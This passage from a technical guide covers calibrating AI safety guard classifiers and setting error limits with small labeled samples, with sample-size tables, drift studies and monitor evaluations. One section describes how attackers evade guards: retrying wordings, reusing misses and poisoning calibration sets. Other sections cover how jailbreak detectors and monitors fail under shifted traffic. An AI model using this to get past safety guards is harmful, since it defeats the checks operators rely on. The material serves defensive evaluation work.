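| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
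| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

The last row shows zero spread only because there is just one way to draw all 2,000 emails. If each set were 2,000 fresh emails, the true false positive rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points under the Beta distribution, and nearly half of the sets would give a rate above the 1% limit. The paper recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples, which is reasonable for a 1% limit but more than an operator needs for a looser one.

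In a simulation with 2% unwanted email, the conformal threshold for BERT reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 70.7% to 77.6%.

The source-shift test shows how the guarantee can fail when the legitimate emails change. It used legitimate emails from Enron's corporate mail and the public SpamAssassin corpus. With the threshold set on Enron mail, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate SpamAssassin mail, about twice the 1% limit. With the threshold set on SpamAssassin mail, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron mail. Claude stayed within the limit in both directions. When the calibration and test emails came from the same collection, no scorer flagged more than 1.1% of legitimate mail. If $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new legitimate emails (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event),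 the false positive rate can be as high as $\alpha + \varepsilon$. This bound is seldom useful because the operator doesn't know $\varepsilon$.

### When prevalence changes

Both limits still hold under pure label shift. If violations become more common but look the same as before, a new violation is still exchangeable with the labeled ones, and the same is true of allowed messages. Partly for this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend class-conditional calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class. The guarantee is exact for a finite sample and requires no estimate of the new prevalence, but each class needs enough labels of its own.

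Even with a limit on the share of violations missed, the number missed can grow as violations increase. If violations at the support service double from 200 to 400 a day, a 10% miss rate means 40 missed violations instead of 20. An operator who wants to limit missed violations as a share of all traffic needs a method that accounts for prevalence.

Podkopaev and Ramdas do this by weighting each labeled example in proportion to $w(y)$, the new share of its class divided by the old share. If violations double from 2% to 4% of traffic, $w(y)$ is 2 for violations and 0.98 for allowed messages. The method computes the threshold from the weighted examples, with one more weight for the new message. Since the new message's class is unknown, the method tries each class in turn.

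This guarantee is also exact if the operator knows the true ratios. If the operator has to estimate them from unlabeled traffic, it holds only in the limit of infinite data. In a test on wine-quality ratings, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Without correction, the sets of predicted labels contained the right label much less often than intended. Correcting with the true ratios restored the intended rate, while correcting with estimated ratios fell slightly short of it.

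Neither version helps if the mix within a class changes. In the earlier example, where news coverage doubles the number of allowed messages about self-harm, the false positive rate at the old threshold rises from 5.6% to 9.2%, although the guard, the definition and the number of violations stay the same. A change of definition is worse because it makes some of the labels used to set the threshold wrong, so the operator has to relabel the calibration set and recompute the threshold.

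### Why attackers break the guarantee

Exchangeability is least plausible for messages from people trying to get past the guard. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. The attacker can then reuse or share the successful message. Suppose the guard misses 5% of 200 ordinary violations a day. If attackers add 100 copies of a message that the guard misses, and the original calibration set contained no such copies, the overall miss rate rises to 37%.

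Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, describe conditions under which a guarantee against attackers could still hold. Their system stops a conversation when the guard's score crosses a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on malicious conversations, labeled with the turn at which the attack succeeds, so that at least a chosen share of attacks end before the user sees an unsafe reply. Attackers may change tactics within a conversation, because the guarantee requires only that whole conversations be exchangeable. This would be true if a developer hired attackers at random from a fixed pool and later faced others from the same pool.

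Real attackers don't come from such a pool. The hired attackers also had to finish before the developer could set the threshold, whereas later attackers can see which conversations the system stops and adjust their next attempt. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is therefore best read as covering only attacks like those in the calibration set. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses conformal methods to look for attacks from new sources, but its power to detect a new source depends on how clearly that source differs from the most similar known one.

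A limit on false positives is more robust to attackers than a limit on missed violations. As Bista and colleagues point out, attackers who disguise their own messages change how many violations the guard catches but not how often it flags legitimate messages. They could break the false-positive limit only by altering legitimate traffic or slipping misleading examples into the calibration set. An operator with hostile users can therefore rely on a conformal limit on false positives, but the measured miss rate applies only to users who aren't trying to evade the guard.

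## How many local examples to label, and which ones

The number of labels an operator needs depends on what it wants to claim. At the support service, about 305 random messages can be enough to establish a 1% limit on false positives. The same messages contain only about six violations, too few for a useful limit on misses. For most claims, the number of labeled violations matters more than the total number of labels, and at 2% prevalence, finding each violation takes about 50 random labels.

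### Labels for a curve

An intercept-only fit needs the fewest labels. If $p_i$ is the fitted probability for labeled message $i$, the standard error of the intercept is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Messages with probabilities near 0 add almost nothing to the sum. At the support service, the sum is about 0.78 for each violation in a random sample, which gives these requirements at 95% confidence:

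| Odds correct to within a factor of | Violations | Random labels at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 5,000 |

Platt scaling also needs labeled violations with low scores, because the slope depends on how the violation rate differs between low and high scores. A random sample of 500 contains on average one violation that the guard didn't flag, and 37% of such samples contain none. If the service used only the flags as scores, a sample with no unflagged violations would push the slope toward infinity and the estimated probability that an unflagged message is a violation toward zero, unless a penalty or smoothed targets prevented it. A random sample of 3,000 contains about six unflagged violations, and the standard error of the slope falls to about 0.07, compared with a true slope of 0.83. A temperature is also a single parameter, which helps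 explain why 100 examples were enough in the WildGuardMix experiment.

Estimating each score range separately costs far more. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, compared how the number of labels grows as the tolerated calibration error $\varepsilon$ (here a root-mean-square error) shrinks:

| Method | Labels, up to constants and logarithms | For ε = 0.05 and B = 10 |
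|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| $B$ separate bins | $B/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000 |
| Scaling, then binning | $B + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | 410 |

The theory doesn't supply the constants, so only the ratios in the last column are meaningful. Separate bins are expensive because each has to estimate its share of violations from its own labels. Scaling-binning avoids most of this cost:

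1. Fit a curve such as Platt's to one part of the data.
2. Use a second part to choose bins that contain equal numbers of messages.
3. In each bin, average the curve's values over a third part, and give every message in the bin that average.

The curve's values vary much less within a bin than labels of 0 and 1 do, so their average is more precise. Only the first step uses labels, so an operator can spend its whole labeling budget on the curve and use unlabeled traffic for the other two steps.

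Binning makes the calibration error measurable. If a curve can produce any value, it may be too high for half the scores in a range and too low for the other half, and averaging over the range will hide both errors. When Kumar and colleagues measured a recalibrated image model with 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

However, equal-sized bins work poorly for a guard. The highest-scoring tenth of the support service's traffic includes all 728 flagged messages and 272 unflagged ones, so with ten bins every flagged message would get the same probability. The guarantee is also relative to the best curve in the chosen family, so more labels can't make a Platt curve level off at one third.

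For binning, Gupta and Ramdas calculate that with 150 labels and a single bin, the estimated share of violations is within 0.1 of the truth with 90% confidence. With ten bins, the same accuracy takes 1,500 labels for a randomly chosen message and 2,900 for all ten bins at once. They suggest five bins for 1,000 labels. On a credit-default dataset, 500 labels were enough for ten bins, so the theoretical counts are cautious. But accuracy to within 0.1, or 10 percentage points, is useless for the support service's unflagged messages, of which only 0.2% are violations. It is more useful for flagged messages, of which 25% are violations. Estimating that share to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 72 labeled flagged messages, and to within 5 points about 286.

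### Labels for an error limit

A conformal threshold with an average guarantee needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labeled examples of the relevant class. For 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen, the count $n$ has to satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$$

| Limit | Average guarantee | 95% confidence | Random labels at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of violations missed | 19 violations | 59 violations | 950 or 2,950 |
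| 1% of allowed messages flagged | 99 allowed messages | 299 allowed messages | 101 or 305 |

These are minimums. With 59 violations, the threshold must be no higher than their lowest score, so one violation with an unusually low score can force the guard to flag a large share of traffic. With more labels, the threshold can be set high enough to miss one violation out of 93, or two out of 124.

An operator may instead want to show that its current threshold meets the limit. With 59 violations, the guard must catch every one. A guard with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass this test only 30% of the time.

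Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labels are needed for such a test to be likely to succeed. They consider a system that acts on some cases and leaves the rest, and that has to show that its error rate on the cases it acts on is at most $\alpha$. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors in $n$ cases that still passes the exact binomial test. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of passing is

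$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=0}^{e^*}\binom{n}{i}\,r^i(1-r)^{n-i}$$

The table gives the number of cases needed per group for an 80% chance of passing. The limit is 10%, and the chance of wrongly certifying at least one group is at most 5%.

| Groups certified separately | True error rate | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

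Each group needs only slightly more labels as groups are added, although fifty groups still need 22,500 labeled cases in total. The gap between the true rate and the limit matters much more. Narrowing it from five points to one takes 30 times as many labels, which roughly matches the usual rule that the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the gap.

By the same arithmetic, if the true miss rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the operator needs 179 labeled violations. At 2% prevalence, finding that many means labeling about 8,950 randomly sampled examples. An operator whose miss rate is close to the limit will usually do better to lower the threshold than to collect thousands more labels.

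Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but a small sample doesn't reliably show which groups to merge. When given the true error rates, Priye and colleagues' planner certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic on average than a simple rule that balanced the groups' sizes. With estimated rates, the gain was 0.5 points. Using separate labels to choose among candidate groupings raised it to 6.0 points. An operator with a few hundred labels should therefore group categories by their meaning in the policy, before looking at the results.

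The vendor 0DIN gives simpler advice in *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to its guard against jailbreaks and prompt injection. 0DIN recommends labeling at least 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, preferably 300 of each, and 1,000 of each to distinguish a 2% false positive rate from 5%. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for error rates, since the exact 95% confidence intervals around measured rates of 2% and 5% stop overlapping at roughly 700 examples.

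0DIN's method for estimating uncertainty is less reliable in small samples. It resamples the labeled prompts many times and uses the spread of the results as the range. If the sample contains no errors, neither does any resample, so the range is 0% to 0%. But when a classifier misses none of 59 violations, the exact binomial upper bound on its miss rate is 5%.

### Flagged and unflagged messages

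Finding violations takes far fewer labels if only flagged messages are labeled. At the support service, 25% of flags are violations, so finding 59 violations takes about 240 labels instead of 2,950. But every flagged message scored at least 0.5, so these labels provide no information about the 20 violations a day that the guard passes.

Suppose the service set a new threshold at the lowest of those 59 scores and claimed a miss rate of at most 5%. That limit would apply only to violations that score at least 0.5. The guard would still miss the 10% that score lower, so the limit for all violations would be 14.5%.

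The 20 missed violations are among 9,272 unflagged messages, or about one in 464. If the service labeled 299 random unflagged messages and found no violations, the share of violations among all unflagged messages could still be as high as 1%. That would mean 93 missed violations a day and a miss rate of 34%.

User reports don't reliably show how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violations at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Public datasets are also risky because the guard may have been trained on them. 0DIN lists three that it used to fine-tune its own guard and warns that the base model's training data may include others.

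The exact counts above also assume independent draws. If one user sent 40 of the 59 violations, the sample contains far less information than 59 independent violations would. The operator can avoid this by drawing at most one message per user, but the error rates are then averages over users rather than messages, unless the operator weights each message by the number of messages that user sent.

### Sampling by score band

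The operator can combine cheap violations with some evidence about misses by dividing traffic into bands by score and labeling a different fraction of each. Suppose 15 of the support service's 20 missed violations score between 0.1 and 0.5. With 500 labels, one possible design is:

| Score | Messages | Violations | Labels | Violations found, on average | Messages each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
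| 0.5 or more | 728 | 180 | 200 | 49 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 600 | 15 | 200 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,672 | 5 | 100 | 0.06 | 86.7 |

This design finds about 54 violations, compared with ten in a random sample of the same size. To estimate prevalence, the operator weights each band's share of violations $\hat p_b$ by the band's share of traffic:

$$\hat\pi = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\hat p_b$$

The standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for 500 random labels. A random sample would need about 2,000 labels to be as precise.

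Each labeled message in the lowest band represents 87 messages, so a single violation there changes the estimates sharply. In about 94% of samples, the service finds no violation in that band and estimates prevalence at about 1.95% and the miss rate at about 8%. In the rest, it usually finds one, and the estimates rise to 2.8% and 36%. The prevalence estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a single sample, so the operator should have a second person check any violation found in the lowest band.

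Instead of using bands, Dobi and colleagues give every item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

$$C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of times users saw the item, $s$ is its risk score and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An operator sampling messages can leave out $C$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a message scoring 0.95 is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one scoring 0. The constant ensures that no message has a zero chance of selection, since weights can't make up for messages that could never have been drawn.

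Pinterest uses $\gamma = 1$. Higher values find more violations but make the weights more uneven, and in the company's simulations precision deteriorated sharply above about 2. Dobi and colleagues monitor this by reporting Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, along with the number of violations found and the width of the confidence interval. The banded design above has a Kish effective sample size of only 132, yet it estimates prevalence as precisely as 2,000 random labels would. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated, but here the heavily weighted band contains almost no violations. The interval width is therefore a better guide.

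The minimum of 59 violations doesn't apply directly to a sample drawn by score band, because such a sample overrepresents high-scoring violations. To set an exact limit on the miss rate, the operator needs a random sample of violations or separate bounds for each band.

### Selection by score and selection by label

Sampling by score doesn't bias the estimated probability of a violation at a given score. Let $D$ indicate that a message entered the labeled set. Bayes' rule gives

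$$P(Y=1 \mid s, D) = \frac{P(D \mid s, Y=1)}{P(D \mid s)}\,P(Y=1 \mid s)$$

If selection depends only on the score, the fraction equals 1. Labeling 27% of flagged messages and 1% of low-scoring ones changes how precisely the operator knows each part of the curve, but not the curve itself. A Platt fit therefore doesn't need weights if the true curve has Platt's shape. If the true curve has a different shape, weights make the fitted curve the best approximation for ordinary traffic and match its average probability to the estimated prevalence.

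Selection by label does change the probabilities. Suppose the service collects 100 known violations and 100 allowed messages, following 0DIN's minimum. At 2% prevalence, a violation is then 49 times as likely to enter the set as an allowed message, so every fitted odds is 49 times too high. A flagged message would get a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.247. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the shares of violations and allowed messages that enter the set, the operator can correct the fit by subtracting

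$$\ln\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}$$

from the intercept, here 3.89. The correction depends on the true prevalence, which the balanced set can't provide. It also requires the 100 violations to be a random sample of all violations. If they came from flags or user reports, the slope will be wrong too.

Selecting messages by keyword or topic causes similar problems when the selected messages are more or less likely to be violations than other messages with the same score. The operator can handle this by recording each message's chance of being selected and weighting the message by the inverse of that chance.

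### Separate adjustments for different kinds of message

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used such weights to fit many small calibration curves at once. They studied an anomaly detector, not a guard model. It sorts inputs into 50 to 200 clusters by a language model's internal activity, then scores each input by its distance from the center of its cluster. The scale of the scores differed greatly between clusters. For one model, a threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs overall flagged none in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in seven others.

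The researchers therefore fitted a slope $a_c$ and an intercept $b_c$ for each cluster, with a penalty for moving away from a curve fitted to all the data:

$$\min_{a_c,\,b_c}\ \sum_{i \in c} w_i\,\ell(y_i,\ a_c s_i + b_c) + \lambda\big[(a_c-a_0)^2 + (b_c-b_0)^2\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss, $a_0$ and $b_0$ come from the overall fit, and $w_i$ is the inverse of the probability of selecting example $i$. A cluster with no labels uses the overall curve, and one with many labels mostly follows its own data. Pulling the coefficients toward zero instead of toward $a_0$ and $b_0$ would discard the score in the clusters with the fewest labels.

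Separate Platt curves for each cluster can change the ranking of messages from different clusters, unlike a single curve with a positive slope. The test data included two kinds of harmless text that the detector had not trained on and often scored as unsafe. Across six language models, calibration raised the AUC of the simpler of the two detectors from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99.

The labeling budget that Chen and colleagues describe as 1% of the unsafe data includes about 3,100 unsafe examples, about 540 unfamiliar harmless texts, and half of the familiar safe data. Even with only about ten examples each of unsafe and unfamiliar harmless text, the AUC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. Much of that gain was possible because the uncalibrated detector did so badly on unfamiliar text, so an operator with a better detector should expect a smaller gain.

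An operator could use the same method with topics instead of clusters, giving self-harm its own intercept and using one slope for all topics. With ten or twenty violations in total, the penalty would have to be strong.

### Choosing labels in rounds

Active evaluation goes further than a fixed banded design. As *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes it, the operator chooses which items to label so that a performance estimate is as precise as possible for a fixed cost. For prevalence, the best number of labels in a band is proportional to

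$$N_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$$

For the support service's two groups, the formula assigns 42% of the labels to flagged messages and 58% to unflagged ones. The shares $p_b$ are unknown at the start, so the operator can label 100 messages, estimate the shares roughly, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. Every band needs some of the remaining labels, even if the first round found no violations in it, because the formula would otherwise assign it none and the operator would never find any violations that the first round missed.

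Which examples to label depends on the purpose. Random messages are almost ideal for checking a limit on false positives, since 98% of them are allowed. To decide whether to block flagged messages automatically, the operator should label mostly high-scoring messages. Labeling only the messages that score closest to the threshold shows whether moving it slightly would help, but the operator can't estimate the overall miss rate from those labels.

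### Annotation errors and disagreement

When violations are rare, an annotator's false positives are as harmful as a guard's. If 2% of messages are violations and an annotator wrongly marks 1% of the allowed messages as violations, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten real violations and five false ones, so prevalence will look like 3%. Missing 10% of the violations would lose only about one.

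Experts at Pinterest found that false positives from the company's labeling model were usually borderline content. Dobi and colleagues compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people before using a new policy measure. If each person independently misjudged 1% of allowed messages, the majority would be wrong on 0.03%. But people tend to misjudge the same borderline messages, so the real improvement is smaller.

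An operator can save effort by having a second person review only the messages first labeled as violations, plus a random sample of the others. In the example, that means reviewing the 15 labeled violations and perhaps 50 other messages, instead of all 500. The reviewer should not see the guard's score, because knowing that a message scored 0.98 may incline them to call it a violation. The calibration set would then make the guard look better than it is.

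Annotators sometimes disagree because the rule itself is unclear, as with PAM's policy for under-13s. The operator can clarify the rule and relabel those messages, or use the share of votes as the target when fitting the curve. If two of three annotators call a message a violation, its target is 0.67. The calibrated probability then estimates the share of annotators who would call the message a violation, which helps the operator decide which messages to send to a reviewer. To check an error limit, the operator still needs one final label for each message.

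### Labels from a language model, corrected by people

A language model given the local policy can label far more messages than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that model labeling at Pinterest cut labeling time by a factor of about 15 and cost by a factor of more than 10.

Using a language model's labels without correction copies the model's mistakes. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used labels from GPT-5-Nano to train small classifiers that estimate when a guard's verdict is wrong and reverse it if necessary. All three guards they tested then agreed more with GPT-5-Nano on both datasets. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the datasets' human labels 92% and 93% of the time. Two of the six combinations of guard and dataset became less accurate when measured against the human labels, and both had originally matched those labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did.

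A 93% agreement rate is also less impressive when violations are rare. If a model disagreed with people on 7% of the support service's messages, there would be more than three disagreements for every violation.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of many model labels. Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for message $x$. With $N$ messages that only the model has labeled and $n$ random messages that people have labeled too, the estimate of prevalence is

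$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The second term estimates the model's average error. As long as the human-labeled messages are a random sample of the same traffic, a poor model makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that calibrating the model's output on the human labels first can make the estimate more precise. Suppose 2% of the support service's messages are violations. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of allowed messages would flag 2.8% of all messages. The table compares ways to estimate the prevalence from human labels on 500 random messages, assuming unlimited model labels.

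| Method | Standard error, percentage points | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.54 | 675 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.48 | 835 |
| Prediction-powered, calibrated first | 0.41 | 1,175 |

Here calibration means replacing the model's "violation" label with 0.65 and its "allowed" label with 0.002, the actual shares of violations among messages given each label. In practice, the operator estimates these shares from the same 500 messages, so the gain would be somewhat smaller.

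In the best case, adding a model's labels makes $n$ human labels as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's labels and people's. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.57. Lee and colleagues also find that whether a model with bias correction beats human labels alone depends on the model's error rates and the true share being estimated. At the support service, the guard's flags have a $\rho^2$ of only 0.21, so 500 human labels combined with them would be equivalent to about 630 at best.

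The correction also works for a Platt fit. The operator fits the curve by minimizing the average log loss against the model's labels on all traffic, plus a correction term. That term is the log loss against human labels minus the log loss against model labels, averaged over the messages that have both. The average fitted probability over all traffic then equals the prediction-powered estimate of prevalence.

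*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 random human labels per condition and separate data for tuning the model's prompt. Thirty labels are too few for rare violations, since at 2% prevalence more than half of random 30-message samples contain none. The advice about separate data still applies, because if the operator rewrites the prompt until the model's output matches the 500 human labels, those labels will underestimate the model's errors on other messages.

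People still have to supply the reference labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that replacing people may be acceptable for well-defined, low-stakes judgments, but that expert ratings remain the standard for safety.

### A separate test sample

A sample used to choose between methods overstates how well the chosen method performs. The operator therefore needs new labels to evaluate the classifier after comparing several prompts, fitting a new combination of category scores, or trying many calibration methods. Sandoval and Topcu use separate data to train their classifiers, calibrate them and evaluate the result.

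A conformal threshold doesn't need a test sample for its guarantee, because the calculation accounts for choosing the threshold from the same scores. An intercept-only fit chosen in advance doesn't need one either. If 500 random labels contain ten violations, setting half aside would leave five for fitting and five for testing, too few for either. Using all ten for the fit and reporting the standard error is usually better.

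Medical research on validating prediction models suggests how many examples a full calibration test needs. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without can be too few for precise calibration estimates, depending on how the predictions are distributed. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calibration curves from simulated samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome, varied widely even though the model was perfectly calibrated. At 2% prevalence, finding 100 violations takes 5,000 random labels on average. The banded design finds 100 with about 920 labels, but nearly all of those violations have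 high scores.

As an alternative for fine-tuned guards, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a guard's error rate using the same examples that trained it, by limiting how much information the fine-tuning can store. The paper's most compact method obtained meaningful bounds from datasets of 792 and 1,344 examples, while ordinary low-rank fine-tuning never did, even with 300,000.

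A held-out sample is simpler for an operator with few labels, and it works for any kind of tuning. If a guard is wrong on 45 of 300 held-out examples, its true error rate is at most about 19%, with 95% confidence. The overall error rate is not very informative when violations are rare, so the operator should hold out separate samples of violations and allowed messages.

### What different numbers of labels support

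The table applies these calculations to the support service. The banded column uses the three-band design above, and its intercept figures assume that an intercept-only fit has the right shape. The violation counts are averages, so a particular sample may contain fewer.

| Labels | Violations, random sample | Violations, banded sample | What a random sample supports | What a banded sample supports |
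|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | A 2% limit on false positives, on average; nothing useful about misses | A rough check for gross errors. If all 50 are flags, precision to within 12 points |
| 200 | 4 | 22 | A 1% limit on false positives, on average; evidence that prevalence is below the developer's 6% | An intercept, with odds correct to within a factor of 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 109 | A 5% limit on misses, on average; a 1% limit on false positives with 95% confidence | A Platt fit; precision of flags to within about 4 points |
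| 3,000 | 60 | 327 | A 5% limit on misses with 95% confidence, if at least 59 violations turn up | A more flexible curve or separate intercepts for a few topics, with over 100 violations left for testing |

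## Whether the calibration lasts after deployment

A threshold fitted to local labels from March is still right in June only if June's messages are similar, the rule is the same, and the guard still scores messages the same way. Several studies have measured how thresholds perform when one of these conditions fails.

### Thresholds on different traffic

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tested seven vision-language models as safety classifiers. The researchers used 8,109 training examples from UnsafeBench, an image dataset, to choose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe inputs. On 2,037 test examples from the same dataset, the thresholds flagged an average of 5.4% to 6.0% of safe inputs, depending on how the researchers computed the score. On HoliSafe-Bench, which has 4,031 inputs that combine an image with a question, the same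 thresholds flagged 16.2% to 17.4% of safe inputs.

Calibrating the scores beforehand didn't prevent this. With curves fitted to UnsafeBench labels, the false positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 19.5% for a single prompt and 17.4% for an average over 15 prompts. Expected calibration error also rose, from 4.2% to 13.3% for the single prompt and from 4.9% to 9.7% for the average. HoliSafe-Bench labels the image and question together, so the definition of unsafe changed along with the inputs.

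In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in false positives when only the source of harmless prompts changed. They tested five jailbreak detectors, four of which use a chatbot's internal activity, on four chatbots. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which were written by real users. The false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot on ToxicChat, and for 19 on WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

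With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the false positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations had higher rates. Calibrating MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat gave lower false positive rates than calibrating it on Dolly, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. With about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the rates were 3.2% to 5.4%. Part of the problem may be that MTK's reference data included other Dolly prompts, and Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts.

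Even new templates for the same tasks can make a threshold unreliable. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a monitor that flags an email assistant's reply if it shares too much text with stored emails. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the replies. For each model, Xiao set the threshold so that at most three of 192 legitimate replies would trigger an alert, and none did. If later replies had been exchangeable with these, each would have had at most a 4/193, or 2.1%, chance of triggering an alert. With new request templates and source formats, the monitor flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%).

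In an earlier run, where calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they were much less informative than 192 independent replies.

A threshold can also send reviewers more cases than planned. Pham and colleagues had their guard decide a case only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise defer to a reviewer. They chose the threshold on synthetic development data so that the guard decided at least 80% of those cases. Without calibration training, it decided only 34% of cases on a benchmark of AI agent records, and 42% and 41% on two policy benchmarks. At those rates, a service that receives 10,000 messages a day and planned for 2,000 reviews would need 5,800 to 6,600.

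The calibration training uses different versions of the same case, such as a chat and an agent record of one event. It penalizes the guard when its confidence on one version doesn't match the probability it gives the correct label on the others. With this training, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases, which restored most of its planned workload. But it was now also deciding harder cases, and its F1 score on the cases it decided fell from 87.5 to 75.0 on the agent records, and from 79.9 to 67.2 and 85.4 to 82.3 on the policy benchmarks.

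These benchmarks probably differ from one another more than an operator's traffic differs from month to month, so the results are most relevant to launching in a new product, language or country. Smaller differences matter too. Bista and colleagues' email threshold produced about twice as many false positives as intended on mail from another source.

### Which changes an operator can correct

Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of change separately in a controlled experiment. They used classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by intent and act only when confident enough, with a target precision of 90%. In one set of scenarios, requests outside the assistant's scope became more common. In the other, the requests stayed the same, but the researchers turned a share of the confident, correct answers into errors, which resembles a change of definition.

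| Change | Response | Precision | Share of requests acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | None | 75.3% | – |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight, true shares known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight, shares estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | – | 0% |

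Reweighting uses the same information as the prior-odds correction and needs no new labels. It restored the target precision when the researchers supplied the true shares, but the system then acted on fewer than half the requests. With estimated shares, the system acted on more requests but missed the target. When the correct answers changed, reweighting could not correct for the change because the requests looked the same as before. New labels restored precision for the smaller change, but the system again acted on far fewer requests. For the larger change, no threshold passed the test, so the system acted on no requests.

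Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labeled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, was slow to detect small changes. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became errors, it detected only 11.3% of the changes within 2,000 probes. Labeling 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 labels, and a change that small adds at most two or three errors to them. An operator who relies on an alarm to find small changes can expect many wrong decisions before it goes off.

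### What unlabeled scores can reveal

The operator can track the flag rate and the score distribution without labels. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by feeding ten categories of harm, one at a time, into traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. Each category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected the change in all 100 runs and raised no false alarms in 90 runs of unchanged traffic. At the median detection, the new category made up 13.4% of traffic, and about 570 of its items had arrived.

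Sandoval and Topcu's own monitor uses the guard's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It detected the change earlier, at a median share of 11.5%, but raised false alarms in 14 of the 90 unchanged runs. The simpler test may be the better choice for an operator who needs to limit unnecessary investigations.

Both monitors were tested on large changes, since each new category could grow to 30% of traffic. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a less visible change, using a toxicity classifier trained on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested on 6,500 comments from 2017. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments, but the average score fell by only 0.07 percentage points and the share flagged by 0.11 points. A comparison of character patterns in the old and new text also stayed well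 below its alarm level. Only monitors that used labels detected the change. About half of the 2017 test comments were toxic, so the size of the increase doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, but average scores can hide a rise in misses there too.

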